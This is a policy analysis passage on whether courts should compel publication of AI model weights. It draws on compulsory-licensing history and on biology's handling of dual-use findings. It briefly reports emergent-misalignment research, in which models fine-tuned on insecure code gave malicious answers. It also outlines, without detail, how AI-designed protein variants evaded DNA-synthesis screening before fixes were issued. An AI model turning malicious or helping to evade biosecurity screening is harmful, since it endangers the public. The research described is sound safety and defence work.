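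Nearly all of the increase Mamrak found came from established Japanese firms with experience in copier technology. Japanese entrants to the American market, including Canon, Ricoh and Konica, concentrated on smaller and cheaper machines. Mamrak found no detectable effect on American firms' patenting, but American buyers still got lower prices and more choice. According to Gilbert (2019), Xerox had mainly made copying faster and better, while entrants after 1975 introduced document feeders and the small "convenience copier".

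Charles River Associates' *How compulsory licensing shaped innovation in the Xerox case* attributes the contrast with Bell to differences in what had kept rivals out. Xerox's rivals were held back mainly by its patents, while Bell's still faced other barriers after the patents were free. Someone who wants a model published to restore competition therefore needs evidence that rivals lack the weights, rather than computing power or customers.

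### Permission without know-how

Another such transfer began in 1918, when the American government, at war with Germany, confiscated the patents of German companies, which led the world in dyes and synthetic drugs. The Chemical Foundation then licensed 727 of the chemical patents to 326 American firms, mostly between 1919 and 1922. Any genuine American person or firm could apply on equal terms, according to the Cato Institute's *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention?*.

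Moser and Voena (2012), in *Compulsory Licensing*, divided organic chemistry into 7,248 narrow fields, of which 336 had at least one licensed patent. They compared how many patents American inventors obtained in each field before and after the war. In the licensed fields, the number rose by about 0.15 patents a year more than in the others, an increase of 20% to 25% relative to the average of 0.62 per field. French inventors, who could not use the licences, showed no such rise.

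The gains were slow to arrive. The strongest effect appears in patents that Americans applied for from about 1928, six to nine years after most of the licences. American firms had permission to make German chemicals, and in some cases they had the confiscated factories too, but they didn't know how to make them. BASF, a German company, had left critical details out of its patent on the Haber-Bosch process for making ammonia, and American firms needed nearly a decade to reproduce the process. During a court case in 1923, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia tried to make a gout drug by following the German patents and failed. Du Pont, an American chemical company, gained about four times as much from a licence of its own as from one that went to another firm, which suggests that people learned mostly by making the product themselves.

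There is only weak historical evidence that companies stop inventing when they expect to lose the results to forced sharing. Xerox filed 16 to 30 fewer patent applications a year after its decree, while others filed 160 more. AT&T built somewhat less on its own patents but kept its research spending steady. Baten, Bianchi and Moser found that invention inside Germany rose by 28% in the fields where Americans had taken licences.

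But AT&T was a regulated monopoly whose permitted profits depended on what it invested, so it had little reason to cut research. Moser and Voena also suspect that compulsory licensing does little harm to incentives when it is a single response to an emergency. An AI company that expected courts to order the publication of every successful model would face a much greater threat, and might train fewer models or shift effort to products that depend on data and services nobody could order it to publish.

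### Forcing out a secret

The European Union's case against Microsoft comes closer to a compelled release, because Microsoft had to reveal information it had kept secret. Offices in the 1990s used servers to share files and printers and to manage who could log in. Microsoft sold both Windows for desktop computers and software for the servers. In 1998 it refused to tell Sun Microsystems, a rival, how the machines in a Windows network communicated with one another.

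In March 2004 the European Commission ordered Microsoft to disclose protocol specifications, the technical descriptions of the messages the machines exchange. The order did not cover program code, according to the official summary, the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 May 2004* (2007). Any company that wanted to build a competing server product could get the specifications on reasonable terms, and the Commission was satisfied that nobody could use them to clone Windows. The American judge in the Google advertising case similarly ordered data-sharing but not disclosure of the auction code.

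The order took years to have any effect. Microsoft set fees that the Commission considered unreasonable, and in February 2008 the Commission fined it €899 million for them (Directions on Microsoft, 2008). By then, no company had taken a licence to make a competing product, according to van Rooijen and Gore in *The Microsoft cases*.

Samba is a free program that lets computers without Windows do the job of a Windows server. In December 2007, its founder, Andrew Tridgell, negotiated an agreement that gave its developers access to Microsoft's documents. *The PFIF Agreement* (Tridgell, 2007) describes the terms. A non-profit paid €10,000 once, and Samba's developers could then read the documents in confidence and publish the code they wrote using them. Tridgell told LWN, a news site for Linux developers, that his team had worked out important parts of the system itself but that the documents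 supplied missing pieces.

In *Bargaining in the Shadow of the European Microsoft Decision*, Page and Childers (2008) called this agreement by far the most important tangible result of the case. They thought Samba was unusually able to use the documents because its developers had spent years studying how Windows machines communicate. They also worried that the disclosures might make cloning easier after all.

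Microsoft went further in 2008 and dropped the fee. By May of that year it had made all its protocol documentation public, according to Linux Today's *Andrew Bartlett on Samba, Microsoft, and Active Directory*. Van Rooijen and Gore count about 50 firms that later licensed the protocols and about 90 products that used them. Yet Windows' share of the server market rose from 60% in 2002 to 68% in 2009 and 72% in 2019. It might have risen further without the order, and customers may have preferred Windows on its merits. The case is decent evidence that rivals will use disclosed information, but not that disclosure reduces a monopolist's share.

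### A licence gives permission, and weights give ability

Anyone could have read Xerox's patents in 1974, because a patent office publishes an invention in return for the inventor's exclusive right to it. The 1975 decree let honest manufacturers sell copiers without being sued, but people willing to break the law gained nothing from it.

Published weights, by contrast, give everyone who downloads them an ability they may not have had before, and people who ignore the model's licence benefit fully. So while a count of patents after a forced licence captures nearly everything the licence did, a count of the useful products built on a published model would leave out the harm. None of these studies examined misuse, and there was little reason to do so for photocopiers.

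American chemists spent most of a decade learning to do what the German patents described, which delayed good and bad uses alike. An AI model comes with much of the skill built in. People still need computers and some expertise to run a large one, but they don't have to discover how to train it. The public benefits and the harmful uses would probably both arrive much faster than they did in the 1920s, and defenders would lose the time that a learning period would have given them.

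Weights give firms less know-how than the old remedies did. After learning to make German dyes, a firm could go on to invent better ones. Downloading a model lets a firm adapt it, but doesn't show how the developer chose the data or kept the training run from failing. Publishing only the weights may therefore create many users but few new developers. The extra patents in the historical studies came from firms that had learned to make things, so the 17% and 20% figures are a poor guide to how much invention would follow from publishing a model.

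The Commission's reasoning about Microsoft is also hard to cite in favour of publishing weights. The Commission ordered disclosure partly because rivals would still have to write their own software, whereas publishing a model gives them the finished product.

### Could a judge have named the winners?

If the people who gained were known in advance, a court could have given the technology only to them. In the Xerox case, they were fairly easy to identify. Patent records from before 1975 would have shown which companies knew how to build copiers, and those with the most experience accounted for most of the gain. In the Microsoft case, the complainant was Sun, and Page and Childers report that IBM, Apple, Sun and Novell all used Samba in their own server products. A list of five recipients would have covered most of the serious competition.

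American chemical firms mostly identified themselves by applying. Du Pont alone took 234 licences.

Bell is the real exception because no judge in 1956 could have listed the small firms that would build on its patents. Some did not exist yet, and most of the uses lay outside the telephone business. This is the best historical argument for opening a technology to everybody. When a technology has many possible uses, as a general-purpose AI model does, a court may not know who has the best ideas for it.

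The decree opened Bell's patents to unknown inventors, but the small firms that built on them still had to apply for a licence. A court could in principle offer a model in the same way, to any applicant who meets published conditions. The Samba agreement also had entry requirements. Tridgell understood them as a way to keep the documents from criminal organisations, and he saw no difficulty in meeting them.

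But applications put people off. Van Rooijen and Gore say that use of Microsoft's protocols increased when the company stopped charging for access. Some of those users would presumably have stayed away if they had needed to pay and sign a contract. A student in Nairobi who wants to try an idea over a weekend would probably not apply to a court-appointed administrator in California. There is no good estimate of how many people a judge would deter by requiring applications.

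### The industry letter and Anthropic's answer

By the summer of 2026 the most capable open-weight models came from China, and the American government was considering restricting them. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI runs on, organised an open letter against such restrictions. Microsoft published the letter, dated 24 July, as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). More than 200 companies and other organisations signed it.

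The signers make four main claims. Open weights let universities and small firms use advanced AI without training a model or paying top prices. They create competition among developers and among companies that sell chips, computing and applications. They let customers keep their data and avoid dependence on one supplier. They also let outsiders examine a model and find faults that its developer missed. The signers concede that a developer loses control of weights after release and that altered versions are hard to trace.

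They give no figures for any of this, and many of them would profit from open models. People who run these models buy chips from Nvidia and AMD and rent computers from Amazon and CoreWeave. That doesn't make the claims false, and several are plainly right. But their answer on danger is incomplete. They say defenders need models as capable as the attackers', which is reasonable for computer security, but they don't mention biological weapons, against which a hospital's own copy of the model would offer little protection.

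Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google were missing from the first list of signatories and signed a few days later, after people noticed. Anthropic, which has never released an open-weight model, did not sign but said that it also opposed a ban. Mike Masnick, who wrote the article, said in his headline that Anthropic "just wants to ban everything that makes them good". He argued that restrictions would push developers worldwide to build on Chinese models instead of American ones.

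The dispute is partly about distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. In June Anthropic had complained to a Senate committee that the Chinese company Alibaba was distilling Anthropic's models on a very large scale. The letter's signers call distillation a normal technique and want separate, targeted rules for unlawful copying. Masnick thought it hypocritical for companies that had trained on other people's books to object. He has a point about consistency, but it does not settle whether distillation spreads dangerous abilities.

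Neither side was arguing for compelled release. The letter opposes a prohibition, and OpenAI and Google could sign it while keeping their best models to themselves. A claimant who cited it in court as proof that the industry favours publication would be overstating it. The letter supports the more modest claim that the public benefits from having good open models available, but it does not settle whether the public needs this particular one.

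### Which benefits need the newest model

For everyday work, an older model will often do. Microsoft and its co-signers themselves advise organisations to save the most powerful models for the hardest problems and use cheaper, specialised ones for the rest. Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue found in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025) that open models cost users far less than closed ones and performed nearly as well, yet closed models handled about four-fifths of the traffic on the service they studied. If buyers already pass up so much of this saving, an extra model published by court order may not save them much more, unless it does something valuable that no open model can do.

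Having the latest release matters even less for independence from a few firms. When Anthropic had to withdraw two models in June 2026, customers who had built products on them had to wait or switch to something else. If a hospital has stored a year-old model on its own machines, nobody else can shut it off. The hospital needs a model that is good enough for its purpose and that it can keep.

Researchers can also learn a lot about how models behave from small ones. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* that a model trained to write insecure code could begin giving malicious answers on unrelated subjects. They saw the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in an open model from Alibaba. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues then reproduced it in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), using open models with only half a billion weights, small enough to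 run on a phone. Anyone with a decent computer could repeat the work. Some dangerous behaviour may appear only in much larger models, though.

Outsiders who want to check a company's claims about a model need access to that model, and for some tests they need its weights. If OpenAI says its newest model is safe, nobody can check that by examining an old one from Alibaba. A few dozen competent teams with enough computing power could do most of this work, provided the company can't choose only friendly teams or stop them from publishing.

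To compete at the frontier, a rival also needs a recent model, because it gains little from technology that customers have already abandoned. The companies able to compete there are few and easy to identify, much as the copier makers were in 1975, so a court can ask them what they would do with a licence.

Computer security is the hardest case. Defenders need early access to tools close to the attackers' best. The security teams given early access to Claude Mythos Preview showed how much a selected group can do. But volunteers and small companies maintain much of the software that everyone depends on, and many of them would never be selected. The letter's argument about spreading defensive tools widely applies most strongly to them. Even so, a public release would give them access at the same time as attackers, and they would be better off getting it some months earlier.

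## How the life sciences handled findings that could help make a weapon

In late 2011, an American advisory board reviewing two unpublished papers on bird flu tried to give defenders a head start. It wanted public health laboratories to have the full details and everyone else to read a summary. Nobody could find a way to arrange this, and both papers appeared in full the next year. Biologists call research like this dual-use, meaning its results can serve both protection and attack. They have handled other dual-use findings differently, and some of those arrangements worked better.

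### Two papers on bird flu

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people, but it had killed about 60% of those known to have caught it. It did not spread easily between people, and nobody knew whether it ever could. Two teams then found that a few genetic changes allowed a laboratory version to pass through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier led one team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the universities of Wisconsin and Tokyo. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded both teams.

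The result mattered to governments, which might not have prepared for an H5N1 pandemic if they thought one impossible. Laboratories could also use a list of the mutations to know what to look for in samples from sick birds. But the list, along with the methods, might help somebody make the virus.

Fouchier announced his finding at a conference in Malta in September 2011. He called his creation "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", and *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* describes how eagerly the press covered it. He sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. That autumn US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, to review both papers.

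The board had no legal power to stop or change the papers, as Epstein notes in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (2025). It also had no precedent to follow. According to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*, nobody had yet withheld the results of a publicly funded project as too dangerous after they were submitted.

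In December the board recommended unanimously that the journals publish the general conclusions and leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. Its members explained their reasoning in an article that the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints. They thought the possible harm was unusually large and outweighed the benefits of full publication. They called the recommendation unprecedented and admitted the assessment was difficult, because it depended on the intentions and skills of people who might want to do harm and on how well prepared the public was.

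### The search for a way to share the details

The plan depended on getting the missing details to the people who needed them. NIH announced in December that the government was working on a secure way to do this. The editors of *Science* and *Nature* said they would decide whether to cut the papers once they knew how genuine researchers would get the omitted details, according to Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire*. That was a reasonable condition, but the government had no system ready. John Steinbruner of the University of Maryland had studied a similar scenario about five years earlier and concluded that the government would need one.

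On 20 January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to stop this kind of experiment for 60 days. In February the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva, including both lead researchers, the journals' editors, American officials, and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. Under tight security they read the full papers and the redacted versions. Then they tried to work out who would qualify to see the redacted details, which organisation would decide, how to send the material safely, and whether it would stay secret.

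The participants gave up within two days on the idea of cutting the papers and sharing the missing information only with laboratories that needed it. No system existed for doing this, and the laboratories were scattered across countries with different laws. Some participants also argued that cutting the papers would achieve little, because the methods were standard and a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing. Richard Ebright, a biodefence expert at Rutgers University, said in Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* that many flu researchers had already seen the papers.

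The lack of a system was a weaker objection than the argument that experts could fill in the gaps. The missing system was a reason to build one, and the WHO group accepted that the world might need one later. The argument about experts would apply even to a perfect system, but it only shows that the cuts would not stop an expert. The board may have been more worried about people with less skill, for whom a complete recipe would make a greater difference.

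CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012) reports that most of the group preferred full publication after a delay, but that Paul Keim, who chaired the advisory board, and Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH's infectious disease institute, did not. Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, told CIDRAP that a meeting with so many scientists would naturally lean against restrictions. He thought society, rather than experts with a stake in the answer, should decide how safe is safe enough.

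The group also set no date for ending the delay. Fidler pointed out in *The WHO Meeting on Controversial H5N1 Research* that this was odd, since the participants had rejected restricted sharing partly because the public health need was urgent.

Export law made restricted sharing harder still. Basic research is normally exempt from export controls, but only while researchers share it openly. According to GBH's *bird flu studies mired in export control law limbo* (2012), the two teams lost the exemption by agreeing to withhold details, and could no longer freely discuss their work with colleagues abroad. When the advisory board met again in March, officials needed American and Dutch licences to let foreign experts read the papers. The experts saw printed copies and had to return them. The law had made it easier to publish the findings than to share them with a few people, and a court that ordered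 restricted access to a model could run into the same difficulty.

### The board changes its mind

The board reconsidered the papers on 29 and 30 March 2012, after both authors had revised them and supplied new data. Officials told the members that a system for sharing the papers with only some people would not be possible, so the board had to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist on the board, said the government had earlier led members to expect such a system.

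All the NSABB members now supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarifications. The board's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons.

The majority thought that nobody could misuse the revised papers in the near future. The data suggested to them that the mutations did not produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. They said they would have to reconsider if the papers included additional information that allowed someone to build such a virus. They had also seen new evidence from the field suggesting that knowing the mutations would help with surveillance, and they feared that American secrecy would damage cooperation with the countries where H5N1 was spreading.

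The minority thought Fouchier's data were "immediately and directly enabling". They believed his modified virus did spread through the air and seemed as harmful as the original, which was known to be very dangerous to people. They were also less hopeful about surveillance, because wild viruses might evolve along a different path and existing networks were too slow to catch a contagious strain before it spread.

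Eighteen experts read the same paper, questioned its author, heard a classified briefing, and still disagreed about what the virus could do. Experts asked how dangerous another technology is will probably disagree too, so their testimony can't be counted on to settle the question.

Both sides did agree that the world urgently needed a controlled way to share sensitive findings. They had just taken their vote without one.

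Michael Osterholm, a member who still had concerns about Fouchier's paper, thought NIH had rigged the meeting. In a letter leaked to *Nature*, he wrote that the agenda and speakers were "designed to produce the outcome that occurred". Maher reports his complaints in *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*. Osterholm said that flu researchers with an interest in the result had dominated the meeting, and that nobody doing frontline surveillance was there to say whether the data would help. He called the security briefing useless. He also warned that Fouchier had already found a further mutation, so the same problem would return with the next paper.

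Osterholm complained that officials had removed the middle option before the vote. He was on the losing side, and NIH had not replied when Maher's article appeared, but Imperiale's account supports his complaint. A judge who is told at the last moment that restricted access to a model is impractical would also be left without a middle option, and the developer or the claimant may have strong reasons to make that claim.

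The US government accepted the board's advice in April. In *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*, Collins (2012) said the findings were directly useful for surveillance and did not appear to enable misuse that would endanger the public.

### The Dutch licence

*Nature* could now publish Kawaoka's paper and did so in May. Fouchier worked in the Netherlands, however, and the Dutch government insisted he needed an export licence to send his revised manuscript to *Science*. He replied that his work was exempt as basic research, and at first he planned to publish without a licence. A ministry spokeswoman said he could face up to six years in prison and a $102,000 fine, according to CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*.

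He then applied under protest. The government granted the licence in late April, and *Science* published the paper in June.

Erasmus Medical Center went to court to establish that scientists don't need export licences for their papers. A district court ruled for the government in September 2013. In 2015 an appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling because the hospital had received its licence and so had no reason to sue. The government still believed that the litigation had vindicated its approach, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). That belief seems hard to justify, because the appeal court never decided whether scientists need licences for their papers.

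This licence was the only legally binding decision in the dispute. The American board could only advise, and the WHO meeting could only seek agreement. An official applying a law about weapons technology made the final decision.

More than fourteen years later, nobody has publicly traced an attack or a laboratory accident to either paper. This is only slightly reassuring, because few people have ever tried to attack anyone with an engineered virus, and those who did would be unlikely to reveal which research they used. The benefits are also hard to measure. In 2012 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) produced an inventory of H5N1 mutations for laboratories to watch for, which is the kind of use that supporters had promised. H5N1 has since infected many mammals, including American dairy cattle from 2024, and scientists routinely check new samples for signs of adaptation.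 They draw on many studies, so nobody can say how much these two help.

### When the review comes too late

The board had faced a similar question in 2005, and answered it much faster. The 1918 flu virus killed perhaps 50 million people. Jeffery Taubenberger and colleagues had recovered its genes from victims' preserved tissue, and Terrence Tumpey and colleagues at the CDC had used them to rebuild the virus. *Nature* was about to publish the last of the gene sequences and *Science* the reconstruction when health officials asked the newly formed board for its view.

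The members approved both papers unanimously within days and asked for extra text about safety and the benefits to public health. Donald Kennedy, the editor of *Science*, said afterwards that he would have published anyway unless the government had classified the work.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the computer scientist Bill Joy wrote in the New York Times article *Recipe for Destruction* (2005) that publishing the genome of the 1918 flu virus was "extremely foolish", because they considered the genome the design of a weapon of mass destruction. The researchers who published it argued that they needed to know why the virus had been so deadly to recognise another like it, and that other scientists needed the sequence to check and extend their work. They also expected modern drugs and people's existing immunity to limit the harm if the virus escaped.

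Later evidence supported that expectation. In 2010 Rafael Medina and colleagues reported that the vaccine against the 2009 flu pandemic protected mice from the 1918 virus. The decision now looks sound, but the process still looks poor. In 2005 the board could not have known about this result, it had only a few days to consider the matter, and the editor did not intend to be bound by its answer.

In the horsepox case the reviewers had even less influence. David Evans and Ryan Noyce of the University of Alberta built the horsepox virus from synthetic DNA, with money from Tonix, an American drug company that wanted to develop it as a vaccine. Horsepox is not a serious danger to people, but its relative smallpox killed about three in ten of those who caught it. Smallpox has been eradicated, and the only known stocks are in two guarded laboratories, one American and one Russian. People who could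 build horsepox from scratch could probably build smallpox too, which would make guarding those stocks less useful.

Evans told a WHO committee about the work in November 2016, and reporters described it the following July. *Science* and *Nature Communications* both declined the paper. *PLOS ONE* published it in January 2018, after the journal's committee on dual-use research decided that the benefits outweighed the risks.

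Evans argued that scientists had long known this was possible in principle, and that governments would plan for it only after somebody had proved it. The WHO committee's response gives his argument some support, since the committee took notice and observed that the work had not required unusual skill, money or time. But that observation also supports his critics. Gregory Koblentz, who studies biological weapons policy at George Mason University, argued that a demonstration makes it easier for others to follow, and that there was little need for a horsepox vaccine when safer smallpox vaccines already existed.

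Nobody is known to have made smallpox in this way. The journals that rejected the paper achieved very little, because each could decide only for itself and the authors needed only one to accept it. By the time any editor saw the manuscript, the virus existed and the most important fact about it, that two scientists with a modest budget could make one, was becoming public. The work was done in Canada with private money, so rules on American government grants did not apply.

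### Holding back one piece

In 2013 Jason Barash and Stephen Arnon of the California Department of Public Health reported a new type of botulinum toxin, found in bacteria from a sick infant. Botulinum toxins are among the most poisonous substances known, and hospitals treat the poisoning with antitoxins that match particular types. The available antitoxins did not work well against the new type in the researchers' tests. Barash and Arnon consulted several US government agencies and then left the toxin's genetic sequence out of their papers. The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* agreed to publish without it, although scientists who describe a new gene normally have to put its sequence in a public database.

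Doctors still learned that the toxin existed. The authors also had a clear reason for secrecy and a natural point to end it, when a treatment became available.

That point came sooner than they might have feared. The toxin turned out to be a hybrid of two known types, and CDC researchers reported in 2015 that existing antitoxin against one of those types neutralised it. The sequence was already public by then. Nobody has reported any misuse, and the delay was short enough to have done little harm to medicine.

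Critics can fairly say that the secrecy prolonged the mistaken belief that had justified it, because without the sequence, outside laboratories could not easily check whether the toxin was new or untreatable. The arrangement ended well because a few public laboratories got the material and had the skill to test it. If Barash and Arnon had kept the material to themselves, people might have believed for much longer that the toxin was untreatable.

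The most recent case involves AI. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer is ordering part of something dangerous. Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues, a team led from Microsoft, used AI tools to design altered versions of 72 harmful proteins, without making any of them, and found that many of the designs got past the software. They described the problem in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, which *Science* published in October 2025.

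The researchers had discovered the weakness two years earlier. Before publishing anything, they told the makers of the screening software, who developed and distributed fixes. The updated programs caught about 97% of the designs that seemed most likely to work. The researchers then published the method in outline and gave the sensitive data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva.

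IBBIS sorts the material by how dangerous it is. Applicants must say who they are, whom they work for and what they want to do, and experts review the request. Successful applicants sign an agreement about how they will use the material and keep it confidential. Under the arrangement, IBBIS can also release material that no longer needs protection, and a successor takes over if the organisation closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS money to cover the running costs.

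### What managed access needs

IBBIS had answers to most of the questions that the WHO meeting could not settle thirteen years earlier. Managed access already existed in 2012, when databases of human genetic information vetted applicants to protect patients' privacy. But the H5N1 dispute showed that managed access takes more than a willingness to share with the right people. An organisation has to hold the material, apply written criteria, keep copies secure, pay for staff, and have legal permission to send the material abroad. Officials were trying to settle all of this in a few weeks, while two famous papers were on hold and the world's press followed the dispute.

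The AI toxin case was also easier. The people who most needed the data were a fairly small number of screening companies and researchers, whereas surveillance laboratories around the world wanted the flu mutations. The authors volunteered for restrictions and had time to plan them. A court could not count on that cooperation from a developer that had just lost a lawsuit, and would have to write the arrangements into its order.

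There are good objections to the IBBIS arrangement too. The AI tools that the team used are publicly available, so a competent person could produce similar designs without IBBIS's permission. The restrictions therefore usefully deny a misuser a ready-made collection and the effort it would save, but not the ability to make similar designs. A member of IBBIS staff helped write the paper, which makes the scheme easier to run but less independent. An applicant whom IBBIS wrongly refuses may also struggle to prove the mistake without seeing the data. One year is too short to judge whether the scheme serves honest applicants well, and its successes at keeping others out would be mostly invisible.

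### American policy moves towards earlier decisions

The H5N1 dispute led the US government to examine dangerous projects before paying for them. The advisory board had proposed an oversight system in 2007, and *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* describes how the board then waited years for an official response. The government issued a policy in March 2012, the day before the board announced its reversal, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*. Agencies had to look for seven kinds of risky experiment on 15 dangerous microbes and toxins. Epstein points out that these checks would have caught both ferret projects when the researchers first applied for money.

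A stricter framework for H5N1 followed in February 2013, a month after the researchers ended their moratorium. Epstein thinks its most important rule, which he calls the "No Blue Sky" principle, was that scientists could make a virus only if it might also arise in nature. Research on a virus that could never arise naturally would protect people only from a danger that the research itself had created.

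In 2014 American government laboratories mishandled live anthrax, found forgotten vials of smallpox, and contaminated a mild flu sample with H5N1. These accidents made it harder to trust any laboratory with an engineered pandemic virus, though none had involved one. A group of scientists called the Cambridge Working Group urged curtailing experiments to create such viruses until somebody had measured the risks. Another group, Scientists for Science, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that laboratories could do the work safely and that nobody could calculate the benefits of unpredictable research in advance. That October the government stopped funding certain experiments on flu and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS.

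The health department lifted its part of the pause in 2017, when it adopted a new system for reviewing proposals that might create a pandemic pathogen. White House guidance that year was also more cautious about publication. It asked only that researchers communicate their results "responsibly", whereas they were expected to share them broadly under the 2013 framework.

The system reviewed four projects in seven years. It approved two with changes, funded only the safer parts of a third, and rejected the fourth. Epstein reports that the people who designed the system were surprised by the low number. In a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 said their institutions did work that might create such pathogens. Those 63 may have misunderstood the definition, or most of the relevant projects may have escaped review. Outsiders can't easily tell which, partly because the health department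 does not always share key information about its risk reviews, according to government auditors at the GAO.

Another policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025, would have brought the separate systems together. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. They missed the deadline, and Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told Reason (2025) there was no practical reason for the delay.

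The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came on 20 July 2026. It bans federal funding for what it calls dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous. It lists seven outcomes, such as making an agent spread more easily, helping it resist treatment, or bringing back an extinct one. The ban covers any project that has a substantial risk of producing one of these outcomes and could seriously harm society. If the risk is less clear, a new independent board must review the proposal first. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

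The ban would cover much of the work described here. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) gives the 1918 flu as an example of an extinct virus that scientists may no longer revive with federal money. The ban would very probably have covered the ferret experiments too.

NIH director Jay Bhattacharya defended the White House's policy on high-risk life sciences research by arguing that some research is too risky to pursue at all, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). This is the strongest argument for acting early, because if nobody makes a dangerous virus, no laboratory can leak it and nobody has to decide whether to publish how it was made.

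The drawback is that officials must judge a project before anyone knows what it will find. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) said the ban would weaken the country's ability to deal with infectious disease. In *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026), even Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter controls, said officials could apply the policy in ways that ranged "from too permissive to too restrictive". His worry seems justified. Whether a project is banned or subject to review depends on whether a risk is "substantial", and according to a footnote, reviewers should also weigh possible medical benefits. Huxiu reports that the government had already paused 40 projects in 2025. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is usually treatable, and those projects were to remain on hold.

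The policy does much less about findings that already exist. It suggests that journal editors "could consider" stricter review of risky manuscripts, and it allows funders to require researchers to warn a journal before submitting one. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, the government's summary, stresses that officials do not intend to impede publication. Both sides of the 2012 vote had called for an organisation to hold sensitive details and share them with vetted scientists, but none has that job, so American officials will have to improvise again if another paper like Fouchier's is submitted.

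Private research also remains outside the ban, although an institution that takes federal money for other work must look for dangerous projects and report them. Purely computational work is exempt too, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person that the government has listed as a concern. Scientists cannot get a federal grant to make a dangerous new microbe in the laboratory, but they can still get one to build software that designs it. The White House has promised that a group of officials will monitor this computational research.

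## How far model weights resemble a dangerous paper

A company that a court orders to release a model is more like a scientist or official who must disclose something under a rule than like Ron Fouchier, who wanted to publish his bird flu paper. Publicly funded science has many such rules. They leave some room to withhold dangerous material, but the people who wrote them were mostly thinking about patients' privacy and the security of buildings.

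### Openness as a condition of a grant

Since January 2023, NIH has required the researchers it funds to submit a plan for sharing their data. It expects them to share as much as they appropriately can, but accepts ethical, legal or technical reasons for holding some back. The researcher proposes the limits, and once NIH staff approve them, the plan becomes a condition of the grant. NIH's examples of good reasons mostly concern the consent and privacy of study participants, so a virologist who wanted to withhold a dangerous dataset would have to argue by analogy.

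Since July 2025 NIH has also required its researchers to make their papers free to read as soon as a journal publishes them. This rule applies only to papers a journal has accepted, so anyone who thinks a paper is dangerous has to object before acceptance. The Gates Foundation goes further and requires grantees to post a preprint, which can appear before any journal has reviewed the work.

A researcher who accepts a grant on these terms is in much the same position as a charity that took donations on a promise of openness. But the researcher knows the rule before the first experiment and can plan what to hold back and ask an official to agree, whereas a court order comes after the model exists.

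### The argument for closing a small part of biology

*Biosecurity in an age of open science* (Smith and Sandbrink, 2022) argues that most biological research should stay open but a small part should not. Openness is useful, in its account, because other scientists can obtain, check and reuse the material. A restricted archive can preserve much of this value. Medical researchers already apply for access to patient records, and in some systems they submit their analysis code and receive results without seeing the records.

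For dangerous software, the two suggested an interface that lets people use a program without having a copy. They cited GPT-3 as a precedent, which OpenAI at first offered to a limited group through its own service while it assessed the risks. Ordering a model's public release would end this kind of arrangement.

They also suggested that when data cannot be shared at all, researchers can publish a checksum, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. A court could ask a developer for a checksum of the model's weights, so that everyone can later confirm that the weights in dispute are the ones the testers examined.

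Smith and Sandbrink worried that preprints weaken the check that journals provide. One analysis they cite found that only 68% of preprint servers did any screening before posting. They knew of at least one paper that had appeared on one server after another had declined it over public health concerns. The horsepox paper had similarly needed only one willing journal. Smith and Sandbrink therefore wanted funders to steer risky work towards servers and archives with proper checks, and somebody to review the danger before the research began.

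They raised the main objections themselves. Access controls can obstruct honest researchers without stopping a determined misuser, and scientists had already complained that one American archive of genetic data was needlessly hard to use. If an archive judges applicants by their institution's record, researchers at little-known universities lose out. A scientist with sloppy or invented data could also claim a security risk to avoid sharing it. To address that last problem, they proposed having qualified reviewers inspect the withheld material, but such reviewers are in short supply and the inspections cost money.

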